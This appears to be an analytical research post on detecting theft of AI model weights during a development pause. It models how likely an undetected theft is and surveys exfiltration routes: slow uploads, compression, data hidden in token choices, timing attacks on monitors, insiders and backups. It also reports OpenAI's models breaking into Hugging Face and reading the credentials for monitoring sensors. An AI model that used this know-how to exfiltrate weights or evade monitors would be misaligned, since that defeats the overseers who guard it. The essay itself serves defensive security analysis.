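With a delay that long, the public would not yet know about a theft that began after March 2025. The models that governments would most want to lock away are newer than that. If someone had copied the weights of Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and the theft took as long as Ding's to become public, people would learn about it in January 2028.

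## How likely is it that a pause has already failed when no alarm has sounded?

A developer that has heard no alarm for five years has some evidence that nobody has stolen its model. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how often thefts happen and what share of them the developer's monitoring could ever detect. Nobody knows either number, and there is no publicly confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's current weights from which to estimate a rate. The inputs below are therefore illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

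### A thousand developers

Suppose thefts serious enough to defeat the pause occur at a constant rate of *L* per year. A fraction *c* of them are detectable, meaning they would eventually come to light, and the owner never learns of the rest. Discovery of a detectable theft happens at a constant rate of *m* per year, starting when the weights are copied. Let *L* be 5%, *c* one half and *m* 1, so that a detectable theft takes a year on average to discover.

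If 1,000 developers each guard a model for five years on these terms, about 779 of them suffer no theft. The other 221 lose their model, 111 of them in a way that their monitoring will never detect. The remaining 110 suffer a detectable theft, and by the end of the fifth year 90 of them have found out and 20 have not. In total, 910 developers have heard no alarm, and 131 of those (14%) have lost their model.

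Without any information about alarms, the chance of a theft would be 22%. Five years without an alarm lower it to 14%, so the silence is only modest evidence that no theft has occurred.

The general formula follows the same steps. With a constant rate, the chance of no theft by year *T* is e^(−LT), so the chance of an undetectable theft is (1 − c)(1 − e^(−LT)). A detectable theft in year *s* has had *T* − *s* years in which to come to light, and it is still hidden with probability e^(−m(T−s)). Weighting this by the chance that the theft happened at time *s*, which is L e^(−Ls) for each small unit of time, and adding up over all times from 0 to *T* gives the second part of the chance of an unknown theft:

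U = (1 − c)(1 − e^(−LT)) + c × L/(m − L) × (e^(−LT) − e^(−mT))

If no alarm has sounded, either there is an unknown theft or there has been no theft at all. The chance of a theft given silence is therefore

U / (U + e^(−LT)).

This calculation counts only the first theft from each developer. Including later thefts would lower the results slightly, because each is another chance for an alarm. The table keeps *L* at 5% and *m* at 1.

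| Years without an alarm | All thefts detectable | Half detectable | None detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 10 | 5% | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 5% | 47% | 63% |

If every theft is detectable, the chance of a hidden theft levels off at *L*/*m*, here 5%. An old theft would almost certainly have come to light by now, so the remaining risk comes mostly from the last year or two. If half are detectable, the chance passes 10% soon after the third year and keeps climbing, because the chance of an undetectable theft grows each year and the absence of an alarm does nothing to lower it. If none are detectable, there would be no alarm either way, so the chance of a theft is the same as if there were no monitoring.

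### Which theft rate?

The theft rate, *L*, matters at least as much as the share of thefts that can be detected. If half of thefts are detectable and five years pass without an alarm, the chance that a theft has gone undetected is about 3% when *L* is 1%, 14% when it is 5%, and 50% when it is 20%.

Security targets don't show which of these is realistic. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario about rapid AI progress, counts a laboratory as robust against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. Because that figure is for one attempt, a laboratory that only just meets the standard has a theft rate of about 5% a year if such an attacker tries once a year, and about 20% if it tries four times.

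The absence of publicly known thefts doesn't rule out the higher rates either. Suppose five laboratories had each guarded valuable weights for four years, and that any theft they discovered would be public by now. That makes 20 laboratory-years with no discovered theft. Even if laboratories discovered thefts at a rate of 15% a year, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in that time. If half of thefts are detectable, a discovery rate of 15% means a theft rate of 30%. The evidence would be weaker still if discovery were slow or companies kept thefts quiet.

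### Rare thefts or poor detection?

Suppose one developer suffers thefts at a rate of 1% a year and can eventually detect all of them, while a second suffers them at 20% a year and can detect only one in twenty. Both suffer detectable thefts at 1% a year. The first has a 96% chance of getting through five years without an alarm, and the second 97%. But if no alarm has sounded in that time, the chance of a hidden theft is 1% for the first developer and 62% for the second.

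Neither developer can tell which of the two it is from the absence of alarms so far. Waiting longer won't help much, because both would expect similarly few alarms for years.

Statisticians face this problem when they count injuries, crimes and other events that people do not always report. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes events that happen at some rate and that people report with some probability. The reports determine only the product of the rate and the probability, so they always fit the assumption that people report every event and the true rate equals the observed one. A developer makes this favorable assumption when it takes a lack of alarms to mean that no one has stolen its weights.

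More data of the same kind may not help. Brennan and colleagues ran simulations with 50 observations in which one factor influenced how likely people were to report an event, and they could not even tell whether it made reporting more or less likely. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) studies incidents that occur at random and that residents report after a delay, which is nearly the structure of the theft calculation. It proves that the number of distinct incidents reported is not enough to work out the reporting rate unless one already knows how often incidents occur and how long they last.

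There is also no neutral assumption to use as a default. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) notes that the expected number of events is infinite if one treats every reporting probability as equally likely and makes a standard uninformative assumption about the rate. The study instead used outside estimates of both incidence and reporting.

A developer can estimate *c* by staging thefts and counting how many its monitoring catches. The estimate applies only to the methods the testers tried, and a foreign intelligence service may have others.

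Uncertainty about *L* also raises the overall risk. Suppose a government initially considers rates of 1%, 5% and 20% equally likely, and half of thefts are detectable. The chance of five years without an alarm is 98% at the lowest rate and still 73% at the highest, so five such years change the government's view of the rate only a little. It should put the chance of a hidden theft at about 20%, because the possibility of the highest rate raises the estimate more than the possibility of the lowest rate reduces it.

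### Dormant faults

Engineers face a similar problem with equipment that has to work only in an emergency. A shutdown valve on a pipeline may stand open for years. If it sticks open, nothing goes wrong until somebody needs to close it. In their course slides on safety systems, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand use the term "unknown unavailability" for the time when equipment is broken and nobody knows.

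The basic formula is short. Let faults arise at rate λ and let the operator test the equipment at intervals of τ. If faults are rare, the chance of one in any interval is about λτ. It is as likely to arise early in the interval as late, so on average it stays hidden for τ/2. The share of time for which the equipment is broken and nobody knows is therefore

λτ × (τ/2) / τ = λτ/2.

One example in the slides is a component that develops two faults per million hours and is tested once a year. The formula implies that 0.9% of the time, it is broken without anyone knowing. On average, about 56 yearly tests would pass before one found a fault, so a long run of passed tests is normal even for equipment that does fail.

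If every theft is eventually detected, the chance that one has happened but is still hidden is also the rate multiplied by the average time a theft stays hidden. At a theft rate of 5% a year, a perfect check once a year would leave an average chance of about 2.5% that a theft is hidden, rising to about 5% just before each check.

Real tests miss some faults. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide faults into those a test can reveal and those it can't, which may stay hidden for the whole life of the system unless an emergency exposes them or the operator overhauls everything. If tests can reveal a share *C* of faults and overhauls come at the longer interval τ′, the average unavailability is

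C × λτ/2 + (1 − C) × λτ′/2.

They give an example with one fault per million hours, yearly tests that can reveal 80% of faults, and an overhaul every ten years. The faults that the tests can reveal add 0.35 percentage points to the unavailability, and the others add 0.88. The fifth of faults that the tests miss therefore causes two and a half times as much unavailability as the rest. Between overhauls, the peaks in the risk curve get higher, much like the values in the middle column of the table above.

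Engineers can measure how many failures a partial test misses if they also have a full test that misses none. In *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010) studied oxygen sensors that operators checked partially every three months and fully once a year. Over 96 sensor-years, the partial checks found 16 failures and the full tests found 35. The researchers calculated from these results that a partial check could reveal 42% of failures. With only the partial checks, the operators would have seen 16 failures and put the failure rate at less than half its true value. A developer in a pause has only partial checks, because no test can prove that nobody else has a copy of its model's weights.

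Operators can also overestimate what their checks cover. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, and the vapour exploded. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011), the tank's gauge had stuck, as it had done repeatedly since August, and the independent switch meant to stop the filling did not work. The switch needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position, but its supplier had not communicated this.

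Aviation regulators limit the risk from hidden faults. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule on system safety, in the Federal Register (2024), has a category for hidden faults that leave an aircraft one further failure away from catastrophe. According to MathPages, a website on mathematics and engineering, the failure rate of such a fault multiplied by the exposure time must be below 1 in 1,000. At a theft rate of 5% a year, a developer could meet that limit only by discovering every theft within about a week. A 14% chance of an undetected theft is far above the limit, though nobody has proposed holding a pause to airliner standards.

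When engineers find a broken valve, they can repair it and restart the count of time since it was last known to work, but discovering a theft does not undo it. The closest equivalent to a repair is a newer model that makes the stolen one obsolete.

### Twenty-three months without polio

In disease control, people have had to draw a conclusion from a lack of detected cases and later found out whether it was true. Nigeria detected no wild poliovirus from August 2014 to June 2016. Most infected people have no symptoms, so the virus can spread unseen. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how confident the authorities should have been after those 23 months.

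One study estimated that Nigeria's two polio monitoring systems, reports of paralysed children and wastewater samples, together had only a 5–9% chance per month of detecting the virus if it was still circulating at a low level. Starting from even odds, the study put the probability that Nigeria was free of the virus at 85%. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. If the chance of detection is 7% a month, the chance of missing the virus for 23 months in a row is about 19%, which raises the probability that it is gone from 50% to 84%.

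In July 2016, the virus was detected in the north-eastern state of Borno. Genetic analysis linked it weakly to a virus last seen there in 2013, so it had probably been circulating undetected since then. This doesn't refute the 85% estimate, which left a 15% chance of such an outcome. By August 2020, when officials certified that Nigeria had eliminated the virus, the same method gave 98%.

An earlier study had reported more confidence in detection. Using data up to March 2015, it estimated an 84% probability that the virus was gone and concluded that, if it was not, a case would almost certainly appear by the end of 2015. No case appeared until July 2016. The study had made only a crude allowance for imperfect monitoring.

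The virus had survived where conflict kept health workers out, so the area where it was most likely to persist undetected was also one of the hardest to monitor. Even so, the standard measures of monitoring quality stayed above target almost everywhere. Nightingale and colleagues also found that their result depended strongly on the odds they assumed at the start, and that it would be too optimistic if the same obstacles weakened both monitoring systems. A developer's estimate would have these weaknesses too, and a thief, unlike a virus, deliberately looks for unmonitored places.

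### If the assumptions are wrong

The theft rate will change during a pause because both attackers and security will change. This has little effect on the contribution of undetectable thefts, which depends on the total risk over the whole period and not on when it was highest. Suppose the rate is 15% in the first year and 2.5% in each of the next four, which adds up to the same 25% as before. If half of thefts are detectable, the hidden chance after five years is 13%, compared with 14% under a constant rate. If every theft were detectable, the hidden chance would follow the current rate and fall to about half its level under a constant rate.

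A constant chance of discovery is also a simplification. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) make a similar one in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, where they give the defender the same chance of noticing a theft on each day of copying. Once the copying ends, the chance of discovery probably falls over time as companies delete logs and staff leave. Some thefts that were detectable at first would then never be found.

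Assuming that monitoring systems fail independently can make them look more reliable together than they are. If two systems each miss half of all thefts independently, together they miss only a quarter, which would cut the five-year figure from 14% to 10%. But if any thief who can evade one can also evade the other, the second system adds nothing. Lundteigen and Rausand consider an arrangement of three sensors that works as long as any two do. They show that if 10% of the faults hit all the sensors at once, those faults cause about 87% of the arrangement's unavailability.

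The developers in a pause may also share weaknesses. Suppose five of them each guard a model whose theft would defeat the pause, and each has a 14% chance of a hidden theft. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one has happened is 53%. If instead one thief finds a flaw in software that all five use, and robs either all of them or none, the chance stays at 14%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, so the chance for one developer is a lower limit for the pause as a whole.

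The most troublesome assumption is that thieves choose their methods without regard to the monitoring. Suppose a developer can detect 90% of methods. If thieves picked methods at random, the hidden chance after five years would be 7%. If half of them know what the developer monitors and avoid it, the detectable share falls to 45% and the hidden chance rises to 15%. Good monitoring may also deter some thieves entirely, which would lower *L*. The calculation can include this effect, but someone would have to estimate its size.

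Thieves can also exploit the timing of checks. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a password, and neither sees immediately when the other has taken it. If the defender moves on a fixed schedule, an attacker who learns it can strike right after each move and hold the resource most of the time. The defender can remove this advantage by moving at random intervals.

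In the game, the defender can take the resource back, but a developer can't take back a copy, so random checks would help mainly by interrupting a theft in progress. A thief who knows the next check is a year away can count on finishing the 23 days of copying in the earlier example. If checks come at random times, on average once a year, there is a 6% chance of one during those 23 days. If they come about once a month, the chance is roughly half.

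The 14% could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. Whatever the exact inputs, a quiet year is evidence against a theft only if a theft would probably have caused an alarm. Silence therefore doesn't reduce the risk from undetectable thefts, which keeps growing as long as such thefts are possible. A clean compromise assessment can lower the figures only for the kinds of theft it can find.

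A developer that wants to rely on the absence of an alarm therefore gains more from detecting additional kinds of theft than from detecting the same kinds faster. Cutting the average detection delay from a year to a month reduces the five-year figure only from 14% to 13%, whereas raising the share of thefts that it can detect from 50% to 90% reduces it to 7%. Faster detection still gives the members more time to respond.

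## What can continuous monitoring catch over several years?

The share of thefts that can be detected depends on which routes out of the laboratory are monitored. Intrusion detection, the continuous monitoring of machines, networks and people for signs of unauthorized activity, works much better on some routes than on others. A thief might send the weights over the network quickly or slowly, hide them in a model's answers to customers, carry them out on a disk, or recruit an employee whose job is to handle them.

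### Fast transfers

A fast transfer is the easiest theft to notice, because few machines need to send terabytes to an unfamiliar address. *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, an entry in the US government's standard catalogue of security controls reproduced by myctrl.tools, recommends comparing traffic with its expected volume and type, and regularly simulating thefts to test whether they are detected.

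Monitoring may raise the alarm too late to stop a theft. At ten gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in the industry, a thief can send out two terabytes in 27 minutes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and has each send a ten-thousandth of the weights. Such a theft could be over before anybody can intervene. The pause would then have failed, but its members would know within hours and could respond.

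Monitoring works only if somebody takes its alarms seriously. Weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff let the test continue, although another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has since begun training its most advanced models offline, with a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*).

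Intruders can also attack the monitoring system. Axios reported that during the same incident, OpenAI's models read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. Someone with such credentials may be able to interfere with the sensors, and security staff would then see nothing unusual.

### Slow transfers and upload limits

A patient thief can stay below any threshold for unusual traffic, so the main defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposed building data centres whose outgoing cables can carry only a small amount of data, with several separately built devices counting what passes. Even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't send data faster than the cables allow.

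In the AI 2027 scenario, an American laboratory that has already lost one model to China trains a new one of about ten terabytes, and closes many of its fast connections so that stealing it would take more than three months. Ten terabytes is 80 trillion bits, and three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so the laboratory has to limit outgoing transfers to roughly 10 megabits per second. Three months is a long time in this scenario because the decisive events happen within a year or so.

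In a pause it isn't. Over five years, a thief needs only about 0.5 megabits per second to move the same file, and a 10-megabit connection could carry out twenty copies. If the weights take up *M* bits, the thief can compress them by a factor *k*, and the holding period is *T* seconds, then a limit protects the model for the whole period only if it is below

*M* / (*k* × *T*).

The highest safe rate is therefore inversely proportional to the length of the pause, and it falls further if the thief compresses the weights. In January 2026, Brown and colleagues found, mainly in experiments on small models, that a thief willing to do some retraining afterwards could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100, cutting the time needed for a theft from months to days. The table gives the highest safe rate for the ten-terabyte model, in kilobits per second.

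| Form of the stolen file | Three months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 10,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Compressed 16 times | 630 | 160 | 32 |
| Compressed 100 times | 100 | 25 | 5 |

Thirty-two kilobits per second is slower than a telephone modem of the late 1990s. Compression makes even Plan A's very slow connections look less reassuring. At three kilobytes per second, copying the two-terabyte model would take twenty years, but it would take 16 months if the thief compressed the model to a sixteenth of its size, and 11 weeks at a hundredth. It is uncertain whether the largest models would tolerate this much compression as well as small ones, but a developer planning for a decade can't safely assume that they wouldn't.

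A company can't set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte, so a limit alone would delay a thief by about a day. But as one reader pointed out, that thief would have to use the whole connection, and somebody would notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. A thief who wants to stay hidden can therefore use only the spare capacity. If a company leaves a fifth of a terabyte a day spare for busy periods, the delay is five days. The paper also shows that a second language model can compress chatbot answers to roughly a tenth of their size before they leave, which would let the company set the limit about ten times lower.

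A withheld model has no customers, so only research results need to leave. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, preliminary draft, March 2026) describes how a laboratory might arrange this. SL5 is RAND's highest security level. The weights would sit in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave. Anything above the cap would have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft lists the size of the cap as an open question. The task force behind it hopes laboratories will be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

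Redwood Research also suggested regularly reshuffling the model's neurons, which suits long holding periods. Neurons can change places without affecting the model's answers, provided their connections move with them, but pieces of the model copied before and after a reshuffle don't fit together. A thief with enough control of the servers could put each piece back into a standard order before sending it, but would have to do this extra work where it may be monitored. If the method works, the thief has to copy the whole model between two reshuffles instead of having the entire pause to do it.

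An upload limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. In the earlier calculation, it lowers the theft rate but doesn't change the detectable share. To detect a transfer slow enough to stay under the limit, the developer has to add up small irregularities over a long time.

Suppose a laboratory normally sends out 100 gigabytes a day, with random daily variation of about 10 gigabytes. A thief adds one gigabyte a day, too little to notice in any single day's figure. After *n* days, the theft has added *n* gigabytes to the running total, while random variation in that total has grown only to 10√*n*. The excess reaches three times the typical variation when *n* = 30√*n*, or after 900 days. By then the thief has taken 900 gigabytes, which is less than half of the two-terabyte model at full size but about seven times the size of a copy compressed 16 times.

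Even this assumes that legitimate traffic stays at 100 gigabytes a day for two and a half years. If it rises by 1% because the laboratory hires a few more researchers, the increase looks exactly like the theft.

### Hiding weights in a model's answers

A model in use must send out answers, and an intruder who controls its server can hide stolen data in them. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the server picks one partly at random. An intruder could use these choices to encode pieces of the weights for an accomplice who receives the answers. The text would still read normally, so a filter that looks for strange messages could miss it.

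The owner can check the model's choice of tokens, because a computer's randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, question and seed, a second machine should choose the same tokens. In the system that Rinberg and colleagues proposed in November 2025, a secure log records every question, answer and seed. An isolated, trusted server takes a random sample of the answers, recalculates which token the model should have chosen at each position and counts the mismatches. It can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes several times less computation than writing it.

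Servers that aren't leaking anything produce mismatches too. Graphics chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which varies with how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. A thief can hide data in these choices, so the check limits how much leaks but can't reduce it to zero.

For one open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information without being detected. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one, so five years would allow up to nine such thefts. They suggested that a leak over months or years may leave the thief with an outdated model. That argument is reasonable in a race, but much weaker in a complete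 halt, when a stolen model keeps its value.

The calculation also depends on nobody tampering with the log or the checking server, and on the intruder being unable to predict which answers the server will check. A developer would have to maintain these conditions for as long as the pause lasts. Rinberg and colleagues leave out physical theft and side channels, which are indirect leaks such as the timing of messages or a machine's power use.

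### A test that can run for years

Rinberg and colleagues scored individual tokens and left each developer to decide how many suspicious ones should trigger an alarm. This is a serious gap for a long pause, because a thief may leave too little evidence in any one answer, while a rule strict enough to be triggered by single tokens will sooner or later flag an honest server. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) tested a way to accumulate evidence across answers while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

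Counting the answers that contain a mismatch would be nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of complete honest answers had at least one, depending on the model. The researchers therefore also measured how far the top token was ahead of its rival, since a mismatch is harder to blame on rounding when the lead is large. In honest traffic, mismatches occurred in roughly 10% to 40% of the closest ties but in fewer than 0.1% of cases where one token was far ahead. The researchers set seven thresholds for the lead and recorded whether each answer contained a mismatch at or above each threshold.

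The test treats each answer as a bet. For each threshold, the evidence starts at 1, and after every answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the stake. The monitor must set the stake before it looks at the answer.

Suppose *q* is 10% and the stake is 5, the most the rule allows in that case. An answer with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If the server is honest and one answer in ten contains a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an intruder raises the share of mismatches to one in two, the average multiplier rises to 3.

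The monitor averages the evidence from the seven thresholds and sounds the alarm when the average reaches 200. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200 coins, however long the play goes on. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general version in 1939. The chance of a false alarm from bad luck in the betting is therefore at most 0.5%. The researchers allowed another 0.5% for the chance that they had set *q* too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, with no time limit.

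The test was tried on four open models. For each model, 125 honest answers were used to choose the thresholds and another 125 to estimate *q*. The simulation then drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each attack and another 1,000 for honest traffic. One attacker didn't know the seed and so couldn't tell which token the checking server would expect. The other knew the seed and changed tokens only in near-ties, at three leak rates.

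| Model | Attacker without the seed: median answers before alarm | Attacker with the seed, lowest leak rate: streams with an alarm | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test caught the attacker who lacked the seed in every stream and raised no false alarms in the honest streams. The researchers also turned the older scoring method from Rinberg and colleagues into a simple alarm that sounded at the first token it rated dangerous. That alarm went off in every honest stream and missed every attack by the attacker who lacked the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had never proposed using their scores this way, so the comparison mainly shows that a per-token rule needs some way to combine evidence before anyone can rely on it.

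The result against an attacker who has the seed depended heavily on the model. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B produce more honest mismatches even where one token is much more likely than the others, which makes the thief harder to detect. The highest leak rates were still only 0.03 to 0.05 bits per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think rates this low could slow a bulk theft enough but wouldn't protect small secrets, such as a password.

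Whether 0.03 bits per token is slow enough depends on how much of the output reaches the thief. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day would leak 3.75 gigabytes a day at that rate, so a thief who received every answer could copy the two-terabyte model in about a year and a half. If the thief's accounts receive only 1% of the answers, the theft takes 146 years at full size, or nine years with 16-fold compression. For a popular service, verification could therefore protect a withheld sibling of the public model through a five-year pause, unless the thief has many accounts or better compression.

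The test's 1% limit on false alarms holds only while the model, hardware, software and mix of questions stay as they were at calibration. A laboratory that changes its software every quarter might have to recalibrate twenty times in five years. If each new test is allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over that period rises to 18%. The laboratory could instead divide the 1% among the twenty tests, but each would then need twenty times as much evidence to raise an alarm, with a threshold of 4,000 instead of 200.

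All the simulated attacks also began with the first answer. The published rule sets the stake according to the average over all earlier answers, so a long honest history makes the monitor slow to react. Suppose honest answers trigger one of the thresholds 2% of the time, *q* is 5%, and an intruder raises the frequency to 50%. If the attack begins after three years of honest service, the average takes about ten weeks to climb above 5%, and until then the stake at that threshold is zero. Restarting the monitor frequently would solve this, but it would either cause more false alarms or require a higher threshold.

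Some of the weakness comes from the small calibration sample. Even if none of 125 honest answers triggers a threshold, the cautious estimate of *q* is 5.6%, so an intruder who triggers it in 5% of answers could continue forever without building up evidence. With 12,500 honest answers, the estimate would fall to 0.06%, and a real laboratory has far more answers than that. But the laboratory would have to be sure that the server was clean when it collected them. If the theft had already begun, the calibration would count the leak as normal.

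A model held offline has no such output channel. Its owner can switch it off, leaving no answers to verify. But safety researchers who study a withheld model have to run it. Its answers would reach a few people inside the laboratory, who would have to get them past the other controls.

### Disks and backups

Network monitoring can't detect someone carrying the weights out on a disk, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold two terabytes. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that there was about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop every theft except those that breach the building's physical security, such as someone walking out with a thumb drive.

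Monitoring here means watching doors, machines and cupboards. Redwood Research suggested a building with a single entrance, searches and X-rays for everyone who leaves, and staff who work in groups of five and watch one another. Greenblatt conceded that metal detectors would miss a storage device without metal. Searches should become easier during a pause, because hardly anyone needs to enter a room where a switched-off model is stored. Computers can log each time someone plugs in a storage device, or their owners can remove the ports.

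A strict upload limit can lead people to carry data on disks more often. Under the draft SL5 standard, large transfers between enclaves must go by encrypted disk, so guards will see authorized people carrying authorized disks out of the building. If a disk is stolen in transit, encryption protects its data unless the thief also gets the key, but network monitors at either end would miss the theft.

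Backups are a weaker point. The owner of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train will keep at least one more copy somewhere in case a fire destroys the original. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to bypass the main security system. A laboratory may also have copies it has forgotten, such as an early version on a researcher's test server or a disk awaiting disposal. Sensors on the main servers can't detect the theft of any of these copies. An inventory of disks would show that one is missing, but not that somebody borrowed it, copied it and returned it.

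Nevo also lists digital access to networks with no outside connection, and leaks through the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. A monitor would probably miss these leaks, since the thief only has to receive the signals. The draft SL5 standard relies on shielded rooms and racks to prevent such leaks.

### Employees with permission

An intruder has to behave abnormally to reach the weights, but an employee who maintains them may not need to, which leaves little for a monitor of abnormal behaviour to detect. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google went undetected for 19 months, even though Google was recording his network activity, because his job gave him a reason to open the documents.

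Theft is easier to detect when there are fewer legitimate reasons to copy the weights. RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the weights freely. A researcher can send questions to the model, or even study its internal workings, through software that never hands over the file. Once nobody's normal work involves copying the weights, any attempt to copy them is suspicious, whoever makes it. A pause should make it easier to enforce a rule against copying, since engineers no longer have to move the model between machines to serve customers or train it further.

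The draft SL5 standard also divides staff into five levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those with more access to the weights, and requires two people for critical operations. As a rough illustration of why the second person helps, suppose 20 employees can handle the weights and each has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief. There is an 18% chance that at least one is willing, but less than a 2% chance that at least two are.

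That figure treats the employees as independent, but a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one of them can ask which colleagues have debts or grievances. Staff turnover also adds possible recruits. If a fifth of the team leaves each year, about 40 people will have held these jobs during a five-year pause. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against such an opponent without the government's help.

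The employees who run the monitoring are a particular risk because they know what it covers and may be able to edit its records. The usual safeguard is to send the records to a separate team that has no access to the weights. Anyone who wants to steal the model unnoticed then needs an accomplice on each team.

Monitoring is weakest at catching leaks of what employees know. RAND notes that this knowledge can leak even through a screen that someone else can see. No alarm can detect that, but a thief without the weights would still have to pay to train the model.

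### False alarms add up

Monitoring all these routes for years can produce false alarms even if each test is unlikely to. Suppose a laboratory runs one test a week, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Over five years, or 260 tests, the chance of having none is 0.99^260, or about 7%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 93%, and the average number is 2.6.

Real thefts are rarer than false alarms. Assuming, as before, a 5% theft rate and that half of thefts are detectable, a laboratory should expect about 0.13 detectable thefts in five years. Even if the weekly test caught all of them, only about one alarm in 22 would be real. If five laboratories take part in the pause, they can expect 13 false alarms between them over the same period. If each also runs separate tests for its network, servers, doors and staff, they can expect more than 50.

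Making each weekly test stricter reduces false alarms but misses more thefts. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1% over five years, the weekly chance has to be about 0.004%. Suppose the readings follow a normal distribution, and a theft in progress raises the week's reading by three standard deviations. In any one week, a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm would catch the theft 75% of the time, and the stricter test only 17% of the time. If the copying takes three weeks, the stricter test lowers the chance of catching it at least once from 98% to 43%.

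Accumulating evidence is a better solution where it is possible, because several mildly suspicious weeks can then count for more than one very suspicious week. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues could do this because they had thousands of tokens to compare with a known correct answer. A laboratory monitoring people and buildings has no such answer, so it has to rely on judgement. People tend to stop looking closely at alarms after ten have turned out to be a faulty sensor or a colleague working late.

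The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm leads to. If two analysts spend a morning checking records, a laboratory can tolerate one a month. If the laboratory has to tell a rival government that the best American model may have been stolen, one in five years could be too many. It makes sense to use sensitive tests to start quiet investigations and to require much stronger evidence before alerting the other parties. However, waiting for that evidence gives an intruder more time, and investigators can close a real case by mistake, as happened in June 2026 when OpenAI staff let the test continue.

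### Counting plutonium and counting bytes

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the problem of slow theft for decades. A plant that handles plutonium could lose it in one large theft or a few grams at a time, and the inspectors have to guard against both. Their basic tool is a balance sheet. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

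Because measurements aren't exact, a nuclear plant's material balance can differ from zero even when nothing has been taken or lost. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian plants, uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. If a large plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year with a 0.5% error in its yearly balance, 40 kilograms could be missing within the normal error. Inspectors therefore draw up balances more often, apply statistical tests to the sequence of results, and use cameras and seals as a backup. Like a laboratory, they have to balance the risk of missed thefts against the risk of false alarms.

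But they have a great advantage, because stolen plutonium is missing from the plant. A thief who takes 100 grams a week for 80 weeks leaves the plant eight kilograms short, and it stays short after the last theft. An inspector who misses the shortfall this year can find it at the next stocktaking, or when the plant closes and workers empty the pipes.

Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory count can't reveal the theft. A monitor has to detect the copying as it happens or keep a record that lets someone identify it later.

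A laboratory could still keep accounts of the data that leaves. It would record every byte sent out, subtract those with a known and verified purpose, and track the unexplained remainder. The smallest useful copy of the model would serve as the threshold, as eight kilograms does for the inspectors. For a two-terabyte model compressed 100-fold, that copy is 20 gigabytes, so over five years the unexplained traffic would have to average less than about one kilobit per second. This may be achievable for a sealed enclave that sends out a few research reports a day, but not for a company network with thousands of users.

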